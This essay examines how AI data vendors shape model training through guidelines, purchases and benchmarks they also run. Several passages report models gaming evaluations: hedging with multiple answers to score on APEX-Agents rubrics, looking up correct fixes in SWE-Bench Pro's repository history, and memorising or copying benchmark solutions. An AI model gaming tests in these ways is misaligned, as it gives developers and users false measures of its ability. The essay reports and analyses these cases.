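The xAI case involves no vendor, but it shows how precisely a lab can define a good answer on a political question. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes the document that new tutors, xAI's name for its data annotators, had to review. People could interpret its ten principles, which included "Be unbiased" and "Do not moralize, preach, or judge", in many ways, but the worked examples removed much of that freedom. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok had said yes, but added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI marked this as a violation because the answer should have been "a hard yes". A tutor who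 thought the qualification was accurate would still have had to mark the answer down.

One xAI worker also believed that tutor training was designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. If so, xAI used screening to back up its guidelines, but this is one anonymous worker's impression. Another worker, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work".

Meta's standards run to more than 200 pages, according to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Willison, 2025), which cites Reuters. A contractor working from a document that long has fewer gaps to fill than one working from ten principles.

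Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, had been allowed to skip questions far outside their expertise when they rated answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini. A change to that rule came to light in December 2024. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that GlobalLogic passed on an instruction from Google to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Contractors could still skip a prompt if essential information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone who knew more.

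Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. But ratings used only to measure a model can still influence what its developer changes next.

Deadlines can matter as much as written rules. OSNews, quoting Bloomberg, describes Google raters without special expertise who assessed answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, sometimes in as little as three minutes each. A rater with that little time can't look up much and will probably favour the answer that sounds right.

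Vendors' workers sometimes help write the rules. The Nation (2025) describes a GlobalLogic rater with a background in education who drafted detailed instructions used in training Google's products. Google presumably had to approve them, but a first draft is often left unchanged when nobody has a strong opinion about it.

Surge's list of websites is the best public evidence of a vendor setting part of a standard by itself. In July 2025, reporters found an open spreadsheet of sites that Surge's contractors were to use or avoid while working on Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 approved sites. These included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the banned sites included *The New York Times* and Reddit. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune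 Anthropic’s AI*, Anthropic said that a vendor created the document "without our involvement", and Surge declined to comment on this point.

If Anthropic is right, Surge decided which sources a trustworthy answer could use. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to distance itself from an embarrassing leak. Surge may also have banned some sites to avoid legal risk rather than because it thought them unreliable.

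The purpose of Surge's safety guidelines is less clear. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document that Surge left publicly accessible online. The guidelines said a chatbot could never give medical advice. It could explain in general terms how people break into office buildings, but had to refuse if the user asked "how do I break into an office building?" Contractors had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", a classification that many AI researchers would dispute.

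Surge said that the leaked document was several years old and purely for internal research, although someone had updated it in July 2024. If Surge wrote the rules in it for its own research, they show that the company can produce a detailed standard, but not that the standard affected any lab's model. If contractors used the rules on a customer's model, the customer may have dictated them. In either case, the leak isn't evidence that Surge imposed its own values on a lab.

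The people who apply such rules may know little about what they are for. In Sofia, the man who managed a project on damaged cars didn't know why the client wanted the pictures labelled. Surge's contractors work through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. The Verge and New York Magazine reported in 2023 that Surge appeared to own several such platforms under different names, according to the *Surge AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Surge has said that its clients demand confidentiality. A contractor who doesn't know which lab is buying the work can't object to how that lab will use it, but can't try to please the lab either, except by following the guidelines.

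### Products that the vendor designs first

With off-the-shelf data, the vendor writes the specification before it has a buyer.

| Decision | Custom data | Off-the-shelf data |
|---|---|---|
| What to make | lab | vendor |
| What counts as success | lab, except where its instructions are unclear | vendor |
| Whether the result is good enough | lab accepts or rejects each batch | lab buys it or doesn't |
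| Which parts to train on | lab | lab |

The vendor has much more formal control over off-the-shelf data, and this type of work is growing. Contrary Research reports that by August 2026 Surge was marketing RL environments as its biggest product. Surge's experts fill each simulated world with people and tasks from their own experience, instead of following a top-down design.

A vendor with formal control over how data is labelled may still defer to what it thinks the buyer wants, as a trial project in Buenos Aires illustrates. A large corporation asked several labelling firms to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and planned to give a contract to the best team. Unusually, it let the labellers invent the categories. One firm's team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others such as pick-ups and SUVs. But several members worried about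 what the client expected, and the quality analyst told Miceli and colleagues, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, argues that a vendor can do better than this if it has no investors to satisfy. Chen owns 75% of the company, according to Contrary Research, and says its independence allows it to put "research and rigor" ahead of publicity. Chen also criticises the Arena leaderboard, where labs compete for the public's votes on the best chatbot answers. In Chen's view, voters don't read answers closely or check their facts, so Arena rewards attractive formatting and emojis.

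Chen's argument is somewhat persuasive, because Surge can afford to lose some sales. Suppose that six labs might buy a $300,000 environment, and that each has a 60% chance of buying if the vendor follows the labs' taste but a 40% chance if it follows a stricter standard of its own. The stricter standard would lower expected sales from 3.6 to 2.4 and expected revenue by $360,000, which is trivial for a company that had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. If the same odds applied to its whole catalogue, however, the vendor would lose a third of its sales. The labs could also buy less strict versions from someone else, so the vendor's stricter standard might not change the models much.

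Surge has been willing to say that a large lab's data was wrong. In 2022 it relabelled GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that Google had sorted by emotion, and found severe errors in 30% of the labels. Google's workers had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Almost any fluent reader would recognise the sarcasm, so the correction rested on facts rather than on Surge's taste. It was also good advertising. An order for preference data that favoured flashy formatting would test Chen's claim better. Chen's criticism of Arena suggests that Surge would dislike such an order, but it doesn't show that Surge would turn it down.

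A lab that disliked Surge's standards could switch to another firm. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor, though the reason isn't public.

### Where vague orders leave room

Much of a vendor's discretion comes from vague orders. Suppose a lab asks for medical answers that are honest about uncertainty. One vendor might reward a reply that lists three possible diagnoses, while another might reward one that gives the most likely diagnosis and how likely it is. Both vendors have followed the order, but they would train the model to talk to patients differently.

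InstructGPT sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspect this was an unintended effect of a loose instruction to labellers to reward humility about what the model knew. Weights also leave room for judgement. In the question about a bank's liquidity ratio, cutting two weights from 7 to 3 changed which answer won. A lab that asks only for weights that reflect importance therefore lets the vendor's expert decide that result.

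A vendor can influence a model in this way without being independent. If it guesses wrong about what the lab wants, the model changes, even though the vendor was trying to do what the lab wanted.

Instructions also tend to become clearer as a project goes on. OpenAI amended its instructions when labellers found them confusing or inconsistent, and a lab that discards early batches can explain what was wrong with them. A vendor keeps its discretion longest in subjects where the lab has no experts. A lab without tax lawyers may not notice that a rubric favours aggressive tax planning over caution, particularly if the model's test scores are rising. A conscientious vendor that noticed would probably ask which approach the lab preferred, and would then have to follow it.

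## How buying decisions steer which capabilities are trained

A lab has to decide to buy training data about tax before anyone can argue over a tax rubric. That decision probably affects the finished model more than most details of the rubric do, because a model that is never trained on tax work is unlikely to become good at it.

### From purchase to capability

Labs mostly pay for data in fields where they expect to find customers and can score the results. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and so expected orders for office work to grow quickly. Mathematics problems are easy to score, but one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, and a founder said that training on them carried over poorly to other abilities.

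Once a lab has money to spend on a field, vendors recruit people who work in it. Foody described how this works for law in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a Sequoia Capital talk for companies that train their own models. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails and files it would produce. AI models help fill in the documents, and Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office software. A model's task might be to compare two oil companies' maximum liability under a statute. Across all fields, Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time workers.

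Foody also reported that after Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks, its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The training used about $500,000 of computing. At $2,000 per task, the price Foody used as an example for law, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much. The model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Mercor chose which results to present, but it compared the same model before and after training, so the new data is the most likely cause of the gain.

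A lab's next order depends partly on how much earlier data improved its model. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese labs check each vendor's data by testing how much it improves a model, and permanently drop vendors whose data is poor. 硅星人 describes one Chinese team that drew a tree of more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 specialised uses. Its researchers add data for one branch, then run an experiment to see whether that ability has improved. In a field without a reliable test, they would struggle to show a gain, and so to justify a second order.

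A lab also gets more from buying data in fields where its model is already partly competent. Foody's ideal task is one that the model fails on a single attempt but completes once or twice in sixteen. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested replacing a task with harder ones once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. Vendors have a reason to go deeper into a field too, because they can't sell a customer the same material twice. According to 硅星人, a vendor that has delivered data on one branch of law has to find another branch for its next batch.

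### Prices and exclusive deals

Prices vary widely with the difficulty of the work.

| Product | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a Slack-style workplace | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50–$10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
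| One record of complex work across several programs, in China | about 10,000 yuan | 硅星人 |

Training material for some capabilities is cheap. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. At about $20,000 each, three hundred copies would cost about $6 million.

Expert tasks cost far more in total. Foody said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such lab would pay $1.2 billion a year, more than half of Mercor's annualized June revenue. Most tasks therefore probably cost less than $2,000, or few labs buy that many.

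A cheap task can also prove expensive if it is faulty. Barber and Denain report an estimate from the training-environment company Mechanize that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task in training. A broken $200 task could therefore waste twelve times its price in computing. This gives labs another reason to keep buying tasks in fields where they know how to recognise good work.

Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, and they affect which fields are worth covering. According to SemiAnalysis, most environment start-ups sell to labs under exclusive contracts and have at most three customers. Mercor has separate teams do some exclusive work for important customers, but Foody said it has also invested hundreds of millions of dollars in datasets that it sells to several buyers. Newer labs generally prefer these shared datasets,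 since it makes little sense for ten labs to build the same thing.

Selling the same tasks to several labs matters most for small occupations. Suppose that teaching a model an occupation takes 2,000 tasks at $1,500 each, or $3 million, whatever the occupation's size, and that a lab expects to earn 0.1% of one year's wages in the occupation. The lab would earn $20 million from an occupation with $20 billion in annual wages, which easily justifies the purchase, but only $500,000 from one with $500 million, so it wouldn't buy tasks for the smaller occupation. A vendor that could sell those tasks to ten labs would cover its costs at $300,000 per lab, less than each lab expects to earn, but an exclusive contract would prevent it from doing so.

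### Where the money goes

Coding is in the greatest demand. SemiAnalysis believes that buyers have even acquired defunct start-ups to turn their private code into environments. Software is a huge market, and programmers have already written many of the tests that a grader needs. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software and kept 21,336 tasks in which tests failed before the change and passed afterwards. Software did this sorting, which would need lawyers in a legal environment.

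Finance and law followed because the work is valuable enough to justify paying experts in those fields. 硅星人 infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour that both work through fields, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science, roughly in order of economic value. For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, then 44 occupations within them.

Vendors generally earn more from fields that matter more to labs, but AI research is an exception. Labs want models that can help build the next model, but they already employ experts who could write the training tasks. Vendors still have some chance of selling in this field, since Google DeepMind has shown interest in buying machine-learning environments, according to SemiAnalysis.

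Other fields attract much less money, though SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that spending on photography, music and design had picked up. No public accounts break down the labs' purchases by occupation, so the best available evidence on neglected fields comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models.

### Mercor's benchmark map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much American work AI benchmarks cover. It uses a US government list that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, such as reviewing contracts or supervising legal assistants. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which models carry out work instead of only answering questions about it. A language model then matched each benchmark prompt to every listed task that applied, and Mercor compared some of the matches with human experts' choices.

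A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this measure, benchmarks cover 208 occupations, or 23%, but only 924 tasks, or 5%. Mercor lists 22 tasks for lawyers, but lawyers would count as covered even if benchmarks tested only one. The share of tasks is therefore a better guide to how much work the benchmarks include. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

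| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Benchmarks cover no occupations in six of the 22 job families. Even among similar jobs, an occupation's pay and size seem to affect coverage. For example, benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI might help with, but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

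In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They found a heavy concentration in computing and mathematics, which provide 7.6% of American jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Unlike Mercor, which borrowed their matching method, they had no stake in selling data to fill these gaps.

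Mercor's high figure for law is consistent with this. Law's 0.3% comes to about 58 of the 19,179 examples that Wang and colleagues counted, enough to cover eleven tasks at Mercor's threshold of five prompts per task. Mercor also included its own APEX benchmarks, and APEX Agents has tasks in corporate law.

The two studies disagree more about the cause. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with larger total wages, and concluded that the AI community is starting with the largest labour markets. Wang and colleagues think convenience matters more than economic value, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to state and score. But Mercor picked its benchmarks partly for their economic value, and limited the number from each job family because software was so common. Those choices would hide some of the pattern Wang and colleagues found. Convenience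 probably explains much of the early concentration on coding, and money probably explains much of the later move into finance and law.

Benchmark coverage is only an indirect sign of what labs train. A lab may own thousands of private tasks in an occupation that no public benchmark covers, or ignore an existing benchmark. Mercor also left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, so a field in which training worked very well could appear to have no benchmarks on its map. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes total coverage look lower than it is.

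Benchmarks and purchases influence each other. Foody said that customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor sets its price based on what leading it is worth to them. A new benchmark can therefore create orders in its field. The customer's model may not become more useful as a result. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that higher scores don't reliably mean better performance in real work.

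### What vendors bring to the labs

Vendors can also influence what labs buy, partly by finding expertise that labs can't get elsewhere. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (Zeff, 2025), Foody gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which may not want to help build models that could automate much of its business. Mercor instead pays up to $200 an hour to people who used to work at investment banks, consultancies and law firms. Some contractors still have their old jobs.

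Foody told a conference audience that what employees know belongs to them. Zeff points out that many employers would take a narrower view of what employees own. Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, though Foody conceded that it may sometimes happen with so many contractors. Other vendors seek records from companies that can no longer object to their use. The Chinese firm Humanlaya, for example, looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak, because old emails and chats help show how a business ran, 硅星人 reports.

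Mercor's recruitment of bankers probably affected how soon the labs trained models for finance more than whether they did so. Labs already wanted to sell to finance, and they had another way to get access to the industry. Anthropic sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses and, according to 硅星人, approached leading financial institutions one by one. Some agreed because they feared falling behind competitors. If banks had kept their methods to themselves, though, training models for finance would have cost more, and a lab with a fixed budget might have turned to insurance or medicine first.

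A vendor would have a stronger claim to have changed a lab's direction if it had noticed a weakness, built a dataset before anyone asked for it and sold it to labs that had no plans in that field. Foody may be attempting something similar with simulated co-workers. He says most people estimate that 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve others, but only about 1% of tests measure how well models deal with people. Mercor expects environments with virtual colleagues to become much more important, along with tasks that would take a person 100 hours or more.

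Even if labs buy both, Mercor may not have influenced that choice. Barber and Denain's interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks and in conversations with users, and Foody said that Mercor developed much of its environment technology with the labs. If Mercor built a dataset first and its customers then moved into that field while other labs didn't, Mercor probably influenced them. If labs that had never seen the dataset moved into the field at the same time, the idea was probably already common.

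The way a lab buys data may also affect how easily a vendor can introduce a new idea. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at some labs often sign their own contracts with vendors, while at OpenAI a central data team handles contracts. SemiAnalysis describes Google DeepMind's buying as decentralised. A vendor with an unusual product may need to convince only one team at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's central buyers can more easily check whether the product fits the company's plans.

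### Do shared vendors make rival models alike?

A few vendors supply most of the big labs, but labs that share a vendor don't necessarily share any data, so their models may still become good at different things. SemiAnalysis argues that post-training is making models less alike, because labs once trained on much the same web text and now each chooses its own environments and experiments. It gives the example of science, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind would end up with different models if they trained on different experiments.

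A vendor makes models more alike mainly when it sells the same off-the-shelf data to several labs, adapts an environment built for one lab to suit another, or applies what it learned from one lab's orders to the next. How often this happens isn't public. Models can also grow alike without vendors, because they learn from the same websites and public code, some developers train on the answers of rivals' models, and every lab wants to sell to programmers and banks.

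A useful comparison would start with which tasks each model gets right, because two models with the same score may have different strengths. Suppose that two models each solve 70% of a set of insurance tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would both succeed on 49% and both fail on 9%, so they would have the same result on 58% of the tasks by chance. A standard measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

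If the models have the same result on 79% of the tasks, κ is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks.

Researchers could then compare pairs of labs before and after they bought insurance data. In an invented example, κ might rise from 0.40 to 0.60 for two labs that bought the same dataset, and from 0.40 to 0.55 for two labs that bought different datasets from different vendors. Because both pairs wanted to enter the same market, that shared aim could explain up to 0.15 of the rise. The remaining 0.05 would be the best estimate of the shared dataset's effect. The researchers would also have to check that neither pair had copied more from other models, and they would need many pairs, because a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

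Chinese labs are an imperfect comparison for labs that buy training data, even though some build their own. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes Lambert's observation that Chinese labs were often better off building environments in-house. 硅星人 reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their purchases in 2026. But SemiAnalysis believes that Moonshot bought environments from Surge, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. If Kimi resembled Claude, this comparison could not show whether the cause was Surge, copying or a shared market.

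On present evidence, models from different labs seem to have similar broad abilities more because the labs serve the same markets than because they use the same vendors. Labs train on coding whether they buy tasks or make them. A shared dataset would more plausibly cause narrower similarities, such as two models making the same mistake on an unusual insurance form.

### Would labs choose the same fields anyway?

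The labs didn't depend on vendors when they chose to train models to code. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to train its V3.2 model, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and code before training environments for office work became a large business. A lab without vendors would still have customers in finance and law, and would probably hire its own bankers and lawyers to help train its models.

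A few large buyers can also speed up useful work. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, and sometimes advises them on building their products. A start-up with one large order can pay its engineers before it has found other customers. Many small buyers would struggle to jointly finance a simulated law firm. The benefits can spread, since Mercor's training tasks also improved its model's score on GDPval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better software skills could speed up work in many other fields.

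This case is persuasive for large, profitable fields. It is weaker for small occupations, where a dataset sold to ten labs might be the only one anybody could afford to make. It also doesn't show that the labs' choices match what the public needs. Saving a teacher an hour may do as much good as saving a banker an hour, but a bank can usually pay more for it than a school can.

More buyers wouldn't necessarily broaden the range of capabilities that are trained. The smaller AI companies that Foody named as Mercor's customers include Harvey, which sells to lawyers; Sierra, which automates customer service; Cognition, which makes a coding agent; and Ramp, which manages companies' spending. They give Mercor income from outside the frontier labs, but mostly for data on work that the labs already want to automate. Data for teaching or nursing would need a buyer that expects to earn money in those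 fields, or a public body or charity willing to pay for it.

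## Vendors that also grade the models

As Foody said, labs buy some of their training data to top a leaderboard. Data vendors run several of the leaderboards, so a lab can buy tasks from the company that will later rank its model.

A vendor uses experts' time and computing to publish a benchmark whose results anyone can read for free, but the benchmark advertises the vendor. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cited two of Surge AI's benchmarks, GDP.pdf for professional documents and Riemann-bench for research mathematics. Surge AI wrote a post about this, which ended by inviting labs to have benchmarks built in their own fields.

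A benchmark also shows labs what their models can't do. Surge AI runs models on its own data to see where they fail, and some of its best benchmark ideas came from odd failures that seemed minor. Another vendor, micro1, concluded from its tax benchmark that developers could gain a lot by making their models better at arithmetic and at carrying figures from one form to the next.

A vendor that finds a weakness in a model can then sell data to fix it. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists model scores and also advertises more than 50,000 tasks "ready to train on today". According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the network of experts behind these datasets also built the test.

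### Three vendors' tests

| Test | Vendor | Size | Scoring | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Tax | Surge AI | 50 assignments, 1,789 files | an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% |
| APEX-1 | Mercor | 400 tasks | average share of criteria met | Gemini 4 Argon, 81.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 240 tasks | expert rubrics, which an AI judge applies | Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2% |
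| Humanity's Last Exam | Scale AI, with the Center for AI Safety | 2,500 questions | an AI judge compares the final answer with the key | 54.8% |

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a tax assignment in which a client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies for a large tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, and a good adviser would warn her. OpenAI's Astra overlooked the deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus found it every time.

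Claude models took the top three places overall, with scores of 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%. If each model attempted all 50 assignments five times, those scores represent 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so their order could easily be due to chance.

Mercor's APEX series covers banking, consulting, law, medicine, accounting and software. APEX-Agents puts a model in a simulated office with email and spreadsheets and gives it work that would take a professional hours. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported in January that the best model completed 24.0% of tasks on its first attempt. By September, after Mercor revised the tasks, the best model completed 68.6%.

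Scale runs more than 20 leaderboards. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how a $500,000 prize pool attracted over 70,000 academic questions. Only 13,000 were too hard for the models of the time, and human reviewers then chose the final set.

### Why a ranking might be biased

The case for suspecting a vendor's ranking has three premises:

1. The vendor sells training data to the labs whose models it ranks.
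2. A ranking that flatters a customer, or a test that every model finds hard, can raise the vendor's sales.
3. Outsiders can't see the contracts, so they don't know who pays the vendor or on what terms.

If all three are true, a vendor might skew a ranking without its readers noticing. Vendors' sales to model makers are easy to establish. Model makers supply about nine tenths of Mercor's revenue, and VentureBeat points out that Scale provides evaluation services to the labs it ranks. Vendors do keep their customers' names secret, though reporters have identified many of them.

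Vendors probably have a stronger commercial motive to make their tests too hard than to favour a particular lab. Unfairly ranking Google first would annoy OpenAI and Anthropic, which also buy data, while a test on which every lab scores 10% gives them all a reason to buy without offending any of them.

The choice of tasks strongly affects how hard a test looks. The testing firm Vals AI also has a tax benchmark, *TaxEval*, which consists of questions about tax rather than folders of messy records. The best model scored 80.38% on it, and Vals has stopped running it on new models because it no longer separates them. A lab that looked only at TaxEval would see little need for tax data, though it would see a great need if it looked only at DAYJOB instead.

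A vendor can also, even by accident, choose tasks that lower one model's score more than another's. Suppose two models each solve half of a pool of tasks, independently of each other. If the vendor keeps only the tasks that the first model fails, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%. A milder version of this problem affects HealthBench Professional, a medical test from OpenAI. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* notes that OpenAI picked examples that were hard for its own models, which makes comparisons with other labs' models less reliable.

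Scoring rules can matter just as much. Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one. Its average score is 90%, but if the pass mark is 95%, it can miss only two criteria and would pass just 22% of the time. A model with a 95% chance on each criterion would pass about 68% of the time, so the threshold turns a 5-point gap in average score into a gap of about 45 points in pass rate. A strict threshold makes sense for a tax return, which one wrong figure can spoil, but it also gives a company that sells tax data a more alarming result to publicize.

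Mercor changed a scoring rule in September 2026. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that some models had learned to give several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The rubrics checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so hedging raised scores. Mercor removed or withheld some of these models' scores, rewrote unclear tasks and adopted a judge that gives hedged answers zero. The leaderboard order changed below first place, and some older models scored more than 20% lower than under the old grading.

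The change had a good reason, since a banker who hands in two valuations hasn't finished the job. But Mercor made the decision, and a lab whose model hedged would have preferred the old rule.

Early access is another possible source of bias. A lab that sees the questions before its rivals do can train on them, or test many versions of its model and publish only the one that happens to score highest. Even an ordinary test run sends the questions to the lab's servers. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* therefore allows a model to appear only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Outsiders have to trust Scale to apply this rule as strictly to Meta, which holds a non-voting 49% stake in the company, as to everyone else.

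A lab can raise its model's benchmark score without seeing the questions if it buys training data that closely resembles them. According to Backlist's *@mercor_ai*, Mercor reported in June that it had worked with Trajectory Labs to train an open OpenAI model on APEX-Agents, and that the model's pass rate rose from 5% to 25%. Judging by Sacra's account, the GLM model that Mercor trained on its own tasks also seems to have ranked first for a time on the corporate law part of APEX. If the same lawyers write the training tasks and the benchmark questions, a model can learn their habits of phrasing and grading as well as the law.

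Some of the improvement was real, since the GLM model also did better on OpenAI's GDPval. If a model improved much more on the vendor's own test than on someone else's test of the same work, that would suggest it had mainly learned the vendor's test.

硅星人 mentions unconfirmed reports that companies in the Chinese data trade have bought test questions to climb leaderboards.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

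The best-documented conflict of interest involves Epoch AI, a research group rather than a data vendor. It announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored about 25% on the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch could publish results for any company's model, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else or reveal OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they didn't know about OpenAI's role even after the o3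 announcement.

Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Besiroglu also pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which would let Epoch check results independently. But a commenter called bruce noted on the Effective Altruism Forum that Epoch was still preparing that set, and said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

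Epoch then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, though OpenAI would still own those problems and see the questions. Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors earlier that an AI company was paying, because the contract had never forbidden it.

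Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and its score may have been legitimate. But readers in December 2024 had no way to judge whether it was, because they thought no lab had access to the problems. A vendor that sells a lab training data and also ranks its models could leave readers in the same position.

### Faulty tests

A ranking can be badly wrong even when nobody has tried to influence it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI helped create it and had three experts check each problem. The company later had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of those 138 problems were seriously flawed.

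In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because they were in its training data.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed. At the time, the best model was failing about 96 problems, so faulty tests could have caused most of its failures. Mercor has since measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%, or about nine failures, so it must be passing at least 73 of the flawed problems. It may have memorised the answers or learned to guess what the tests check for.

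OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that the data vendor Scale had built from 1,865 problems in 41 software projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve audited a sample of the benchmark and concluded that its automatic graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve had a reason to find fault, because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, at the same time.

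In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirmed the problem, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, so it isn't a neutral judge either, but its first audit criticised a test it had helped make.

Scale's mistakes didn't affect all labs equally. The test environment contained the project's full history, including the correct fix. Datacurve found that two versions of Claude Opus looked up the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while the two leading GPT models never did. Scale had apparently given Anthropic an accidental advantage, which misled readers who relied on the ranking just as deliberate favouritism would have. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because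 some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Humanity's Last Exam has had similar trouble. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. Scale's own later review put expert disagreement in chemistry, biology and health at about 18%. The second and third models on Scale's leaderboard are 0.06 points apart, which means very little with that many disputed answers, though Scale gives models the same rank when their margins of error overlap.

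### Do vendors favour their customers?

No published study seems to have tested whether vendors' benchmarks favour their customers. Researchers could adapt Baghai and Becker's approach to studying credit ratings in India by comparing how two vendors with different customers rank the same models. They would need to know who the customers were and allow for the possibility that a customer's model does well because the vendor's data improved it.

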